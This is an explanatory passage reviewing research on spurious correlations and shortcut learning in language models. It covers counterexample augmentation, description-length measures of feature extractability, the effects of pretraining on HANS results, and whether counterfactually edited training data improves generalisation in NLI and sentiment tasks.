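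These averages cover target features that behaved very differently. When the target was "contains a 1", which is about as easy to detect as "contains a 2", the network learned the right rule with only one counterexample for every 10,000 "both" examples. When the target was a pair of identical neighbors, even one counterexample for every "both" example was not enough. The network stopped relying on the number 2 but did not reliably use the target feature, except in some runs with a very large number of target-only examples.

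For that hardest feature, the effect of counterexamples also depended on how many target-only examples were in the training data. With at most 10, no number of counterexamples reduced the error on target-only test cases, as one would expect if the network learned to answer "yes" only when both features were present. When target-only examples made up around 1% of the training data, adding counterexamples sometimes increased this error.

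### Why small additions can make a model worse

Some accuracy curves were U-shaped, falling before they rose. Jha and colleagues explain this as a change from one rule based on the spurious feature to another. The table shows which kinds of example each rule gets right.

| Rule | Both | Neither | Spurious-only | Target-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" if there is a 2, otherwise "no" | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
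| Always "yes" | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Always "no" | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
| "Yes" if the target feature is present | Right | Right | Right | Right |

Before augmentation, the networks behaved as in the top row. When the researchers added up to about 2,000 target-only examples, or 1% of the training data, accuracy rose on target-only and "both" cases but fell or stayed flat on "neither" and spurious-only cases. The networks had begun to answer "yes" even when the sequence had no 2, which moved them towards the second row. With more target-only examples, all four accuracies rose together, which is impossible for a network that uses only the spurious feature.

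Jha and colleagues checked this with a second measure. A network that detects only a 2 must output "yes" equally often for "both" and spurious-only examples, because each contains a 2. The difference between those two rates shows whether the network uses the target feature. This difference stayed flat at low levels of augmentation and grew at higher ones. At low levels, then, the gains on one kind of example merely offset losses on another.

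Adding counterexamples produced a similar but noisier pattern. For the two hardest target features, the networks eventually reached perfect accuracy on every kind of test example except target-only. They seem to have used the target feature when a 2 was present but still answered "no" whenever there was no 2.

The rule-switching account describes the test results well, but it can't fully explain what the networks learned. With 2,000 target-only examples and 100,000 "neither" examples, a network that always answered "yes" when there was no 2 would be wrong on 98% of those training examples, so training would strongly discourage that rule. Jha and colleagues suggest that the networks at this stage learned something else that worked on the training sequences but not on the test sequences, such as which pairs of numbers tend to occur together.

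Someone who tested only on new counterexamples would miss much of this. HANS has the same limitation. Every hypothesis in it consists of words from its premise, so it contains "both" and spurious-only examples but no target-only ones.

### Measuring how easy a feature is to detect

Calling one feature harder than another is vague, so Jha and colleagues and a follow-up study measured difficulty with description length, also called minimum description length (MDL). This is how much data a sender has to transmit to give the correct labels for a list of examples to a receiver who already has the examples. The more easily a classifier can predict the labels, the less the sender has to transmit.

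The calculation works in blocks. A classifier trains on the labels sent so far and predicts the next block. If it gives probability p to a correct label, that label costs −log₂ p bits. The classifier then trains on the larger set and predicts the block after that, and so on. The description length is the total cost:

MDL = sum over all examples of −log₂ p(correct label)

Guessing between two labels gives each a probability of 0.5, so encoding one label takes 1 bit and encoding 2,000 labels takes 2,000 bits. A classifier that gives every correct label a probability of 0.99 needs only about 0.0145 bits per label, or 29 bits in all. A feature that a classifier learns accurately after a few examples therefore has a short description length. If the classifier needs many examples, the early blocks take many bits to encode and the total is high, even if it eventually reaches perfect accuracy. Description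 length can thus distinguish between features that a model can learn equally well in the end.

In the number task, Jha and colleagues found description lengths ranging from about 280 bits for "contains a 1" to about 250,000 bits for identical adjacent numbers.

The follow-up, by Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, compares the two features with each other. Their measure of relative extractability is

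MDL(s) / MDL(t)

where s is the spurious feature and t the target feature. A value above 1 means that the target feature is easier to extract than the spurious one. They predicted that the higher this ratio, the fewer counterexamples a model would need.

They first reran the number task, replacing some of the 200,000 examples with counterexamples instead of adding counterexamples to the set. They used no target-only examples in training. For "contains a 1", the ratio was about 1.26, and the network made no errors on any kind of test example once counterexamples made up 0.1% of its training data. For "first equals last", the ratio was about 0.001, and the network failed on target-only cases even when counterexamples made up a large part of the data.

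The measure is somewhat crude. Lovering and colleagues ranked "first equals last" as the hardest of the four features, whereas identical neighbors ranked hardest in the 2020 study. The description length for "first equals last" was about 398,000 bits for 200,000 examples, nearly twice what guessing would give. Lovering and colleagues attribute such values to classifiers that overfit the small early blocks and then made confident mistakes. The large gap between the easy feature and the other three is clear, but the order of those three is less clear.

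### Twenty pairs of features in English

Lovering and colleagues then tested pretrained language models on deciding whether generated English sentences are grammatical. In one of the twenty training sets, the target feature was whether a word like "ever" appears where a negation permits it, and the spurious feature was whether the sentence contains a negation at all. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" has both features. "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is a counterexample because it contains "not" in a position where it does not permit "ever".

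The other training sets covered similar rules, subject-verb agreement, and sentences with a missing object, such as "I know what you recognized". The spurious features included sentence length, particular words, tense, and singular or plural nouns. Each training set began with 2,000 examples. Counterexamples made up 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the data, and the researchers recorded the lowest share at which a model achieved a nearly perfect F1 score, above 0.99.

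They then calculated the rank correlation between this share and relative extractability. A correlation of −1 would mean that models always need fewer counterexamples for pairs whose target feature is relatively easier to extract.

| Model | Correlation with MDL(s)/MDL(t) |
|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 |
| T5 | −0.67 |
| Recurrent network with GloVe word vectors | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 |

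The pretrained models used the target feature without any counterexamples when it was clearly easier to extract than the spurious one. When it was much harder to extract, they used it only if counterexamples made up a large share of the training data. Yet BERT and T5 could learn all twenty target features when there was no competing shortcut, so a model can be able to learn a feature and still not use it because another feature is easier.

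This may explain why BERT, as Min and colleagues suspected, does not connect its grammatical information to its answers in NLI. The fact that a classifier can eventually recover information from a model is weak evidence that the model will use it. Its use depends on whether it is as easy to recover as surface features like word overlap.

Several things limit this evidence. It covers only twenty pairs, which are not fully independent because they come from just three areas of grammar. For some models, the difficulty of the spurious feature alone predicted the results almost as well as the ratio did (−0.73 versus −0.74 for RoBERTa). T5 may have needed more counterexamples because the researchers fine-tuned it differently from how it was pretrained. Lovering and colleagues also say they have not shown a causal relationship. One way to test for it would be to train a model to make a feature easier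 to extract, then check whether it needs fewer counterexamples.

The English test sets also had no target-only examples, which are hard to generate for these rules. A model that answered "grammatical" only when both features were present would therefore have passed. The correlations show how many counterexamples it takes to stop a model from relying on the spurious feature alone, but not how many it takes to make the model rely on the target feature alone.

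### Why networks prefer easy features

Other researchers have found the same preference in tasks that don't involve language. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained a small network on lists of ones and zeros with two features. A single layer could detect the easy feature, while the difficult one required combining inputs nonlinearly. The network preferred the easy feature even when it matched the label 80% of the time and the difficult one matched it 90% of the time. The network tended to prefer whichever feature a simple classifier could read more accurately from it before training.

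Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call these two properties availability and predictivity. They generated data in which they made one feature more available by scaling up its input values, then compared each network with a statistically optimal classifier. A network could prefer a feature that was right 85% of the time to one right 90% of the time if the less reliable feature was 64 times larger. Linear models showed little of this bias, but adding just one nonlinear hidden layer produced it, and deeper networks had more of it. The researchers also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that two-layer linear networks lack the bias, while two-layer networks with a common nonlinear function have it.

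Part of the reason is that networks learn some features faster than others. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures a feature's availability by how well it lines up with the patterns that a network fits fastest, and this measure can be applied to realistic datasets as well as artificial ones. Learning one feature early also removes most of the error that would otherwise cause the network to learn a slower one.

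*Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that networks learn the right feature more slowly when the spurious one is simpler or more strongly correlated with the label, and that they retain the spurious feature even after fully learning the right one. If the same is true of language models, counterexamples may teach a model to override a heuristic in some cases without removing it.

### What pretraining changes

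Availability depends on what a network can already detect, so pretraining should change how many counterexamples the network needs. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested this by pretraining twelve versions of RoBERTa, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They compared these with the published RoBERTa, whose training text they estimate at 30 billion words.

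They built twenty tasks, each combining one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. In one, every sentence labeled "yes" has a main verb ending in "-ing" and has "the" before "a", so a model can learn either rule. They then tested each model on sentences where the two rules give opposite answers, using sentence patterns that were not in the training data. They scored each model from −1, for consistent use of the surface rule, to 1, for consistent use of the linguistic rule.

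Most models could learn the four linguistic features when nothing competed with them, and models pretrained on only 1 million words could learn two of them. Models needed far more pretraining text to prefer these features over surface ones. When no examples distinguished the linguistic rule from the surface rule, only the published RoBERTa often chose the linguistic rule, and even it chose the surface rule much of the time.

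Warstadt and colleagues next replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training data with examples that fit only the linguistic rule. The table below shows roughly where models began to favor that rule.

| Words of pretraining | Share of separating examples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Close to 0% |

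Among surface features, the models relied little on sentence length but heavily on capitalization. In a task where either irregular past-tense verbs or capitalized words could predict the label, the published RoBERTa switched to the linguistic rule when 10 of 10,000 examples separated the two features. Models pretrained on 100 million or 1 billion words needed 100 such examples.

Some of these separating examples had only the surface feature and others had only the linguistic one, so they ruled out the "both features" solution that counterexamples alone leave open. The linguistic features were also simple, such as whether a sentence contains an adjective. Warstadt and colleagues expect inference to need more data because it combines syntax, meaning and knowledge of the world, and they note that RoBERTa still uses surface rules on such tasks.

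In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found a similar benefit from pretraining in NLI. They trained each model on MNLI for up to twenty passes instead of the usual three or four, and averaged the results of five runs. A network with BERT's structure but no pretraining scored 49.9% on HANS. BERT scored 62.5%, and RoBERTa, which has the same structure but was pretrained on about ten times as much text, scored 74.1%.

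Pretraining helped these models generalize from the few counterexamples already in MNLI, but the models still needed those examples. Tu and colleagues removed non-entailed pairs from MNLI, starting with those that had the most word overlap. HANS accuracy fell, and most of the pretrained models were near chance by the time 6.4% of the data had been removed. Removing the same number of random pairs had no such effect.

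Models also take longer to learn from rare examples. BERT's accuracy on MNLI leveled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until around the tenth. For non-entailed pairs with at least 80% overlap, the training error took more than fifteen passes to approach zero. A researcher who stops training once accuracy on ordinary examples levels off may conclude that a set of counterexamples is too small when the model has not finished learning from it.

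### Feature strength in a newer model

An informal experiment from August 2026 tested many more features against each other in Qwen3-1.7B, a small recent language model. The researchers chose 37 features of short passages, including language, tone, the presence of computer code, and whether a passage contains a falsehood. They fine-tuned the model to separate, for example, Spanish code from English prose, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code. In that case, it had learned to classify by language. They ran 1,326 such tests, covering 663 pairs of features in both possible combinations.

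A single number for each feature, its "strength", predicted most of the results. As with chess ratings, the difference between two features' strengths predicts which will win and by how much. Strengths estimated without a given pair still predicted the winner of that pair 92.4% of the time. The strongest features included language and the use of digits in place of letters, and the weakest included falsehood, harmful advice and flattery.

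Strength resembles relative extractability, but it is calculated from the contests themselves, so it does not explain why one feature wins. The average change a feature made to the model's internal activity over a passage predicted the winner after fine-tuning only moderately well (rank correlation of 0.63).

The researchers also trained the model on three of the four kinds of example and tested it on the fourth, labeling the added kind according to the weaker feature. This resembles adding counterexamples and testing on target-only cases. The model got the fourth kind right in 69% of pairs, but it failed consistently when one feature was much stronger than the other. Similarly, in the number task, counterexamples worked for easy target features and not for hard ones. When two features were about equally strong, fine-tuning often failed differently, and about 40% of runs ended with the model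 giving the same answer to nearly everything.

AI agents carried out most of the experiments, and the researchers did not review the code in detail. They think it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong, but they put the chance that the overall picture is right at around 80%. They worry most about the quality of the passages, which language models wrote.

### How often is the heuristic still right?

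Perhaps the simplest explanation for the difference between BERT and the number task is that the added examples made the overlap heuristic much less reliable. The following approximate calculation, which none of the papers makes, starts from McCoy and colleagues' count of complete-overlap pairs in MNLI, where 2,158 support the heuristic and 261 contradict it. It treats every added inversion as another pair that contradicts the heuristic.

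| Inversions added | Pairs that contradict the heuristic | How often the heuristic is right | BERT's accuracy on non-entailed overlap cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 261 | 89% | 0.28 |
| 101 | 362 | 86% | 0.46 |
| 405 | 666 | 76% | 0.71 |
| 1,215 | 1,476 | 59% | 0.73 |

In the number task, the spurious rule is still right 98% of the time with 2,000 counterexamples and 100,000 "both" examples. Lowering that figure to 76% would take about 31,000 counterexamples, while 405 inversions are enough to do so for MNLI.

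Comparing the two experiments by share of the whole training set is therefore misleading, because only examples with the spurious feature affect how reliable that feature is. The 405 inversions are 0.1% of MNLI but 14% of its complete-overlap pairs, whereas the 2,000 counterexamples are 1% of the number data but only 2% of the sequences containing a 2.

The percentages for MNLI are rough, partly because some inversions change the form of a verb, so their overlap is not quite complete. Excluding the 133 contradictions that a model can predict from a dropped negation, the heuristic is right 94% of the time before augmentation and 80% after adding 405 inversions. Tu and colleagues counted 727 contradictions in MNLI instead of 261, presumably because they matched words differently, and their method would probably change the number of supporting pairs too.

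Reliability probably explains part of the difference, but it does not explain these other results:

| Experiment | How often the spurious rule is right | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number task, "contains a 1", with 1 counterexample per 10,000 "both" examples | 99.99% | The network uses the target feature |
| RoBERTa, irregular verbs against capitalization, with 10 separating examples in 10,000 | 99.9% | The model uses the linguistic feature |
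| Number task, identical neighbors, with equal numbers of counterexamples and "both" examples | 50% | The network usually fails to use the target feature reliably |

A model can abandon a rule that is almost always right if a better one is easy to find, and it can fail to find the better one even when the old rule has become useless. In the August 2026 experiment, the number of counterexamples mattered, but their share of the data did not. Jha and colleagues could not separate the two because they always started with 200,000 examples. If only the number mattered, 2,000 counterexamples should have worked better than 405, so other differences between BERT and the number task would have to explain why they did not.

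Pretraining is the most obvious difference. BERT had already learned a lot about English grammar from billions of words, while the recurrent network started from random weights and had to learn the idea of a repeated number from the task itself.

The two training sets also differed in how much the models had to learn beyond the shortcut. In the number task, the presence of a 2 initially gave the right answer for every example, so the network didn't need to learn anything else. Complete-overlap pairs make up only about 0.6% of MNLI, so BERT had to learn other ways of judging entailment for the rest, including more than 128,000 target-only examples. Counterexamples are therefore more likely to suffice when added to MNLI than when added to data where the two features almost always occur together.

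The experiments also defined success differently. Min and colleagues reported accuracy on counterexamples in new constructions. Counterexamples improved accuracy on similar cases in the number task too, but Jha and colleagues emphasize the failure on target-only cases, which HANS does not contain. MNLI's test examples include many target-only cases, and BERT's accuracy on MNLI did not fall after augmentation, so there is no sign that the inversions harmed its performance on them.

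The difficulty of the target feature matters even when the model and its pretraining stay the same. Tu and colleagues trained models directly on 11,990 examples from either HANS or PAWS, whose sentence pairs also have high word overlap. Every model quickly reached 100% on HANS. On PAWS, accuracy rose slowly, and the models struggled to reach about 90% even with all the examples. HANS sentences are generated from templates and average 9 words, while PAWS sentences average 21 words and have more complex structure. A PAWS pair may differ only in whether something is classy for the rich and trashy for the poor, or the reverse. A few hundred counterexamples may be enough to teach BERT that "the lawyer saw the actor" differs from "the actor saw the lawyer", but far too few for sentences like those in PAWS.

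## Do minimal edits that flip the label improve generalisation?

In Jha and colleagues' number task, networks needed both counterexamples and target-only examples to identify the right rule. Editing existing training examples can supply both. When someone changes a few words to flip the correct label, everything left unchanged appears with both labels, including shortcuts nobody has noticed. Researchers call training data with such edited copies counterfactually augmented data (CAD). CAD has helped models judge whether reviews are positive or negative. In NLI, it has mostly worked no better than the same number of ordinary examples, and it has not removed the overlap heuristic.

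### How annotators edited the examples

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) hired online workers to edit IMDb film reviews and SNLI sentence pairs so that a given new label became correct. The workers had to keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes.

One worker made a negative review positive by changing "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raising the rating from 3 stars to 8. Another made praise sarcastic by putting quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic". The resulting training set has 1,707 original reviews and an edited copy of each.

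For NLI, workers edited each original pair to produce the two other labels, once by changing only the hypothesis and once by changing only the premise, so every original pair has four edited copies. The premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall" entails "Students are indoors", and a worker changed that hypothesis to "Students are on the soccer field", which contradicts the premise. In another pair, a worker changed "An elderly woman" in the premise to "An elderly person", so that it no longer entailed "There is an elderly woman in a crowd". After three other workers had checked each pair, the training set had 1,666 original pairs and 6,664 edited ones.

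In the original reviews, "romantic" tended to appear in positive reviews and "horror" in negative ones. When a worker edits a positive review of a romantic film to make it negative, the result is a counterexample to the first shortcut. Editing a negative review that never mentions romance to make it positive produces a target-only example. Workers could produce both kinds of example without knowing about the shortcut.

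### Results on original, edited and unfamiliar text

The table shows the accuracy of BERT and a support vector machine (SVM) on original and edited test reviews. The SVM here is a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word.

| Training reviews | SVM: original | SVM: edited | BERT: original | BERT: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
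| Both sets (3,414) | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,414 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The SVM trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on edited ones. Training only on edited reviews caused nearly the same problem in reverse, because "horror" was now associated with positive reviews. When the SVM was trained on both sets, words like "horror" and "romantic" stopped predicting the label. BERT relied less on such words, perhaps because its pretraining text did not have the same patterns.

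The gains also extended to other kinds of text. Kaushik and colleagues tested five types of model on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets, comparing training on the combined set with training on an equal number of original reviews. The combined set did better in 14 of 15 comparisons. With it, BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon, from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp and from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets.

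For NLI, they tested BERT only on SNLI and on edited SNLI pairs:

| Training pairs | SNLI | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,666 original | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| 1,666 original and 6,664 edited | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| About 8,300 original | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| About 500,000 original | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

Training on the edits helped most on pairs with edited premises. In these pairs the same hypothesis appears with two different labels, so a model that ignores the premise must get many wrong. The edited training data also made hypothesis-only shortcuts less useful. A network that saw only hypotheses scored 69.0% on SNLI after training on the full original set, but 44.0% after training on the combined set.

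But the same pool of workers wrote the edited training and test pairs under the same instructions, so high scores on the test pairs are weak evidence of generalization. Testing a model on HANS after training it on the HANS templates has the same problem. Training on the full SNLI set also gave higher scores on edited hypotheses than training on the combined set, although it used sixty times as many pairs.

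### Why editing should work

In a follow-up, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offered a causal explanation. Suppose that a hidden factor z affects both x₁, such as the words that express an opinion, and x₂, such as the film's genre. Only x₁ determines the label y:

x₁ = bz + u₁

x₂ = cz + u₂

y = ax₁ + u₃

The factor z and the u terms are independent and normally distributed. A linear regression on exact measurements of both features gives x₂ a weight of zero, because genre adds no information once the opinion is known. But if x₁ is measured with some error, x₂ becomes useful, because it carries information about z and therefore about x₁.

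For example, if a, b, c and all the variances equal 1, the weights on x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0 without measurement error. With an error of variance 1, they are 0.6 and 0.2, and they approach 0 and 0.5 as this variance grows. Text has no measurement error in the usual sense, but Kaushik and colleagues suggest that a model's imperfect representation of the text has a similar effect.

Editing a review is like setting x₁ by hand, without regard to z. Genre then carries no information about the opinion, and its weight returns to zero even if the model still observes x₁ with error. The same holds if the reviewer's opinion causes the words instead of the other way round. The editor then supplies the review that the same person would have written with the opposite opinion.

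If this account is right, damaging the edited words in the training data should lower accuracy most on unfamiliar text, while damaging the other words should lower it less there, or even raise it. The researchers tested this by replacing words in the original training reviews with random ones. The table shows how accuracy changed when they replaced all the edited words or all the other words.

| Words replaced | SVM: IMDb | SVM: Yelp | BERT: IMDb | BERT: Yelp |
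|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that people edited | −11 points | −28.7 | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| All other words | −10 points | +1.5 | −16.1 | −13.6 |

The results roughly fit the prediction, although losing the other words did not help BERT. The pattern did not appear when the researchers instead chose the words using automatic measures of importance.

They ran a similar test on NLI using words that people had highlighted as the reason for a label. BERT's accuracy on one half of the MNLI test data fell from 75.6% to 53.3% when they replaced the highlighted words, and to 70.8% when they replaced the rest. This comparison is less fair because they used only pairs with at least ten highlighted words, and many of these pairs had more highlighted words than other words.

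These tests are good evidence that people edit words that matter. But the causal argument assumes the edits change every feature that matters, and a minimal edit usually changes only one or two.

### Comparisons at equal size

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether the NLI edits help on other datasets. They trained RoBERTa on the combined set of 8,300 pairs, on five random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,666 originals alone. For each training set, they ran the model 20 times with different settings and compared the median scores.

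Training on the combined set gave better results on MNLI than training on the originals alone, but no better than training on the same number of ordinary pairs. The results were similar on most of the diagnostic tests, which included Naik and colleagues' stress tests and a set covering word meaning, sentence structure, logic and world knowledge. On the negation stress test, the combined set gave worse results than either alternative, so adding 6,664 edited pairs to the 1,666 originals made the model less robust to negation.

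Accuracy on HANS, presumably on its non-entailment cases, stayed below 3% throughout.

One likely reason the edited copies did not help is that they repeat most of the original text. The combined set had 42,500 different four-word sequences and 4,800 different words, compared with 60,200 and 6,200 in an equally large ordinary sample.

Four years later, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison for both tasks in *PairCFR*, using the same human edits and training sets of equal size. They averaged results over ten runs for sentiment and seven for NLI.

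| Test | BERT: ordinary | BERT: with edits | RoBERTa: ordinary | RoBERTa: with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 90.2% | 88.2% | 92.7% | 90.1% |
| Four other sentiment datasets (average) | 85.4% | 86.3% | 87.1% | 87.6% |
| SNLI | 78.9% | 73.5% | 85.2% | 80.9% |
| MNLI | 58.4% | 59.7% | 70.8% | 70.6% |
| Negation stress test | 41.0% | 35.4% | 52.5% | 45.8% |
| Word overlap stress test | 50.8% | 54.7% | 61.8% | 64.8% |

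The MNLI and negation results agree with those of Huang and colleagues. The gains on the word overlap test may be due to chance, since scores varied a lot between runs. The sentiment gains are much smaller than in the original experiments, at about 1 point for BERT instead of 4 or 5. Three of the datasets come from the same sources as before (Amazon, Yelp and Twitter). On Yelp, both models did slightly worse with the edits.

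### What an edit costs

Comparing datasets of equal size is only fair if an edited example costs as much as a new one. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal studied this in *More Bang for Your Buck* (2020) using BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about paragraphs. Workers changed up to four words of a question to reverse its answer, and kept trying until a RoBERTa model had low confidence in its answer. This expanded about 4,000 questions to 17,000.

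If a new question costs 1 unit and an edit costs r, a budget b pays for C groups of c questions, where each group has one original and c − 1 edits:

b = (1 + (c − 1)r) × C

If an edit costs as much as an original question (r = 1), a budget of 1,500 pays for 375 groups of four, or 1,500 questions. If an edit costs a third as much, the same budget pays for 750 groups, or 3,000 questions.

Khashabi and colleagues found that when an edit cost as much as a new question, replacing new questions with edits made no difference on two of the three test sets. When an edit cost at most 60% as much as a new question, the edited data did better. They paid $0.20 per edit and estimated that a new question costs about $0.60. At that ratio, they put the gain at about 10% on questions edited by experts and 5% on MultiRC, a different question-answering dataset.

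They also trained RoBERTa on full-sized sets:

| Training questions | BoolQ | BoolQ edited by experts | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 9,400 ordinary | 86.1% | 71.1% | 70.3% |
| About 9,700, three quarters of them edits | 78.6% | 69.3% | 76.5% |
| Both sets together | 85.5% | 76.4% | 78.8% |

Huang and colleagues cite this work as evidence that ordinary data does better than edited data at equal size and cost. The table supports this for BoolQ itself, but the edited set did better on MultiRC and only slightly worse on expert edits, a difference that could be due to chance. The two smaller test sets have only 260 and 339 questions. The bottom row may be the most practical result, since someone who already has ordinary data can add edits to it.

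For NLI, edits may take too long to give an advantage over writing new examples. In Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton's pilot studies, workers took about four minutes to revise a sentence. Huang and colleagues also cite other research from 2020 in which editing an example took about as long as writing a new one.

### Features that annotators leave alone

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how accurate edits can make a model worse. In one example, the premise is "The lady is standing next to her two children who are eating a pizza" and the hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something". An annotator turns the hypothesis into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". Every other word in the hypothesis now appears equally often with each label, so a classifier that counts words gives those words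 zero weight. That includes "two", even though changing it to "three" would also have made the hypothesis false.

They formalize this with a linear model. The label is 1 or −1, and each feature is a random number with variance 1 whose average has the same sign as the label. Suppose, for example, that the averages are 0.6 for a real feature that annotators edit, 0.8 for a real feature they leave alone, and 1 for a spurious feature. An edit moves a feature to the typical value for the opposite label.

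Linear regression then gives each feature that still predicts the label a weight equal to its average divided by 1 plus the sum of these features' squared averages. Without edits, that divisor is 1 + 0.36 + 0.64 + 1 = 3. If annotators edit both real features, the spurious one no longer predicts the label, and the divisor is 2. If they edit only one, neither the spurious feature nor the other real feature predicts the label, and the divisor is 1.36.

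The last three columns show test accuracy when the spurious feature predicts the label as it did in training, when it is unrelated to the label, and when it predicts the wrong label.

| Training data | Weights (edited, unedited, spurious) | Shortcut works | Shortcut unrelated | Shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.20, 0.27, 0.33 | 92% | 76% | 50% |
| Edits to both real features | 0.30, 0.40, 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
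| Edits to one real feature | 0.44, 0, 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |

Editing one feature removes the shortcut, but it also removes the better of the two real features. When the shortcut is merely unrelated to the label, the model would have done better with no edits.

Joshi and He measure error as the average squared difference from the output of the ideal model, which is trained on complete edits. In the "unrelated" case, the error is 0.167 without edits and 0.235 with edits to one feature. In general, if m is the squared average of the edited feature (0.36 here) and the squared averages of the real features add up to 1, the error with incomplete edits is 1/2 − m/(1 + m). This exceeds 1/6, the error without edits, whenever m is below 1/2. Joshi and He give a threshold of about 0.77, but they leave out a term in their proof for the relationship between the edited and unedited features.

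The model may also explain why results depend so much on the test set. Edited test sets are close to the "reversed" case, where even incomplete edits help. Reviews of kitchen appliances resemble the "unrelated" case, because a film's genre is mostly irrelevant to them. SNLI and MNLI share many shortcuts, so a language model that stops using these shortcuts may lose accuracy on both.

In *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023), Qiu and colleagues show that ordinary classifier training has the same tendency. An original and its edited copy share their unedited features, so changing the weights on those features moves the model's output in the same direction for both. Training can separate the two more easily by changing the weights on the edited features. They call the resulting neglect of unedited features the "myopia phenomenon".

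### Tests by type of edit

To check whether real edits have this effect, Joshi and He sorted the SNLI edits into six types. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single type, then tested it on every type. The baseline was trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. The results are averages over five samples of training data.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
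|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.1% | 71.4% | 73.8% | 69.1% | 66.8% | 63.6% |
| Word replacements | 81.8% | 74.0% | 74.9% | 72.4% | 68.8% | 67.0% |
| Insertions | 71.1% | 79.0% | 71.7% | 68.2% | 57.8% | 68.8% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.2% | 76.6% | 75.4% | 70.8% | 67.3% | 70.4% |

The results of training on insertions fit the theory best. Accuracy rose by about 8 points on other insertions, but fell by 4 points on word replacements and 9 on negation (the negation test has only 80 examples). Training on word replacements raised accuracy on every type of edit.

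The effect also depends on the sample. In Joshi and He's main experiment, which used one sample, training on word replacements gave accuracy 3 to 6 points below the baseline on all five other types of edit. The harm largely disappeared when they trained on 7,000 pairs, of which only a tenth were edits. There, no type of edit lowered accuracy on any test by more than 1.5 points, presumably because the ordinary pairs kept the other features useful.

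On BoolQ, where edits made up about 7% of the training data, training on word replacements improved accuracy on every type of edit tested, including from 61.0% to 70.8% on questions with changed numbers. Training on negation edits lowered accuracy on word replacements from 65.8% to 63.2%, a difference within the variation between runs.

### Edits can create new shortcuts

Annotators who edit examples take some of the same shortcuts as those who write new ones. When Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton's workers turned an entailment into a contradiction, "no" was among the words they inserted most often. Joshi and He found that hypotheses with a negation were even more likely to be contradictions in the edited data than in the originals.

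Models learned this pattern. On the negation stress test, a model trained on edited data scored 49.6%, compared with 57.5% for one trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs. On MNLI pairs whose hypothesis contains a negation but does not contradict the premise, the first model scored 55.7% and the second 63.3%. This pattern probably explains why Huang and colleagues' models also did worse on negation.

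The edits also strengthened the link between word overlap and entailment. Among pairs where the premise contains more than 90% of the hypothesis's words, a larger share were entailments in the edited data than in the original data. This is probably because the usual way to make a hypothesis false is to insert a word that the premise lacks, such as "drinking" or "soccer". The insertion reduces the overlap and changes the label, which fits the heuristic.

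Models trained on either kind of data scored below 10% on the non-entailed cases of HANS. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton list seven common kinds of hypothesis edit, and none involves swapping the subject and object. The annotators added details, changed numbers and replaced people, places and actions, but they rarely had a reason to reuse the same words in a different order. Min and colleagues' 405 automatic swaps did far more to reduce reliance on this heuristic than the 6,664 human edits, because each swap changes the label but keeps the word overlap.

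### Why some experiments find gains and others do not

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Adding edits to a small dataset usually helps, as it did in Huang and colleagues' experiment on MNLI, but adding the same number of ordinary examples may help just as much. Joshi and He found that SNLI edits beat ordinary pairs on MNLI only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. More ordinary examples keep adding new features, while more edits mostly repeat the same few types of change.

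Whether edits help also depends on the model, for a similar reason. In Joshi and He's comparison, BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI with edits and 59.7% without, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% without. They suggest that RoBERTa gains less from edits because, as Tu and colleagues found, more pretraining helps a model learn from rare examples in ordinary data.

The method may suit sentiment analysis better than NLI. A long review usually expresses its opinion in several places, and an annotator has to change many of them to reverse it. In NLI, changing one word is often enough to flip the label, and many different words would work. Edits to reviews would therefore be more complete in Joshi and He's sense, although nobody has measured this directly.

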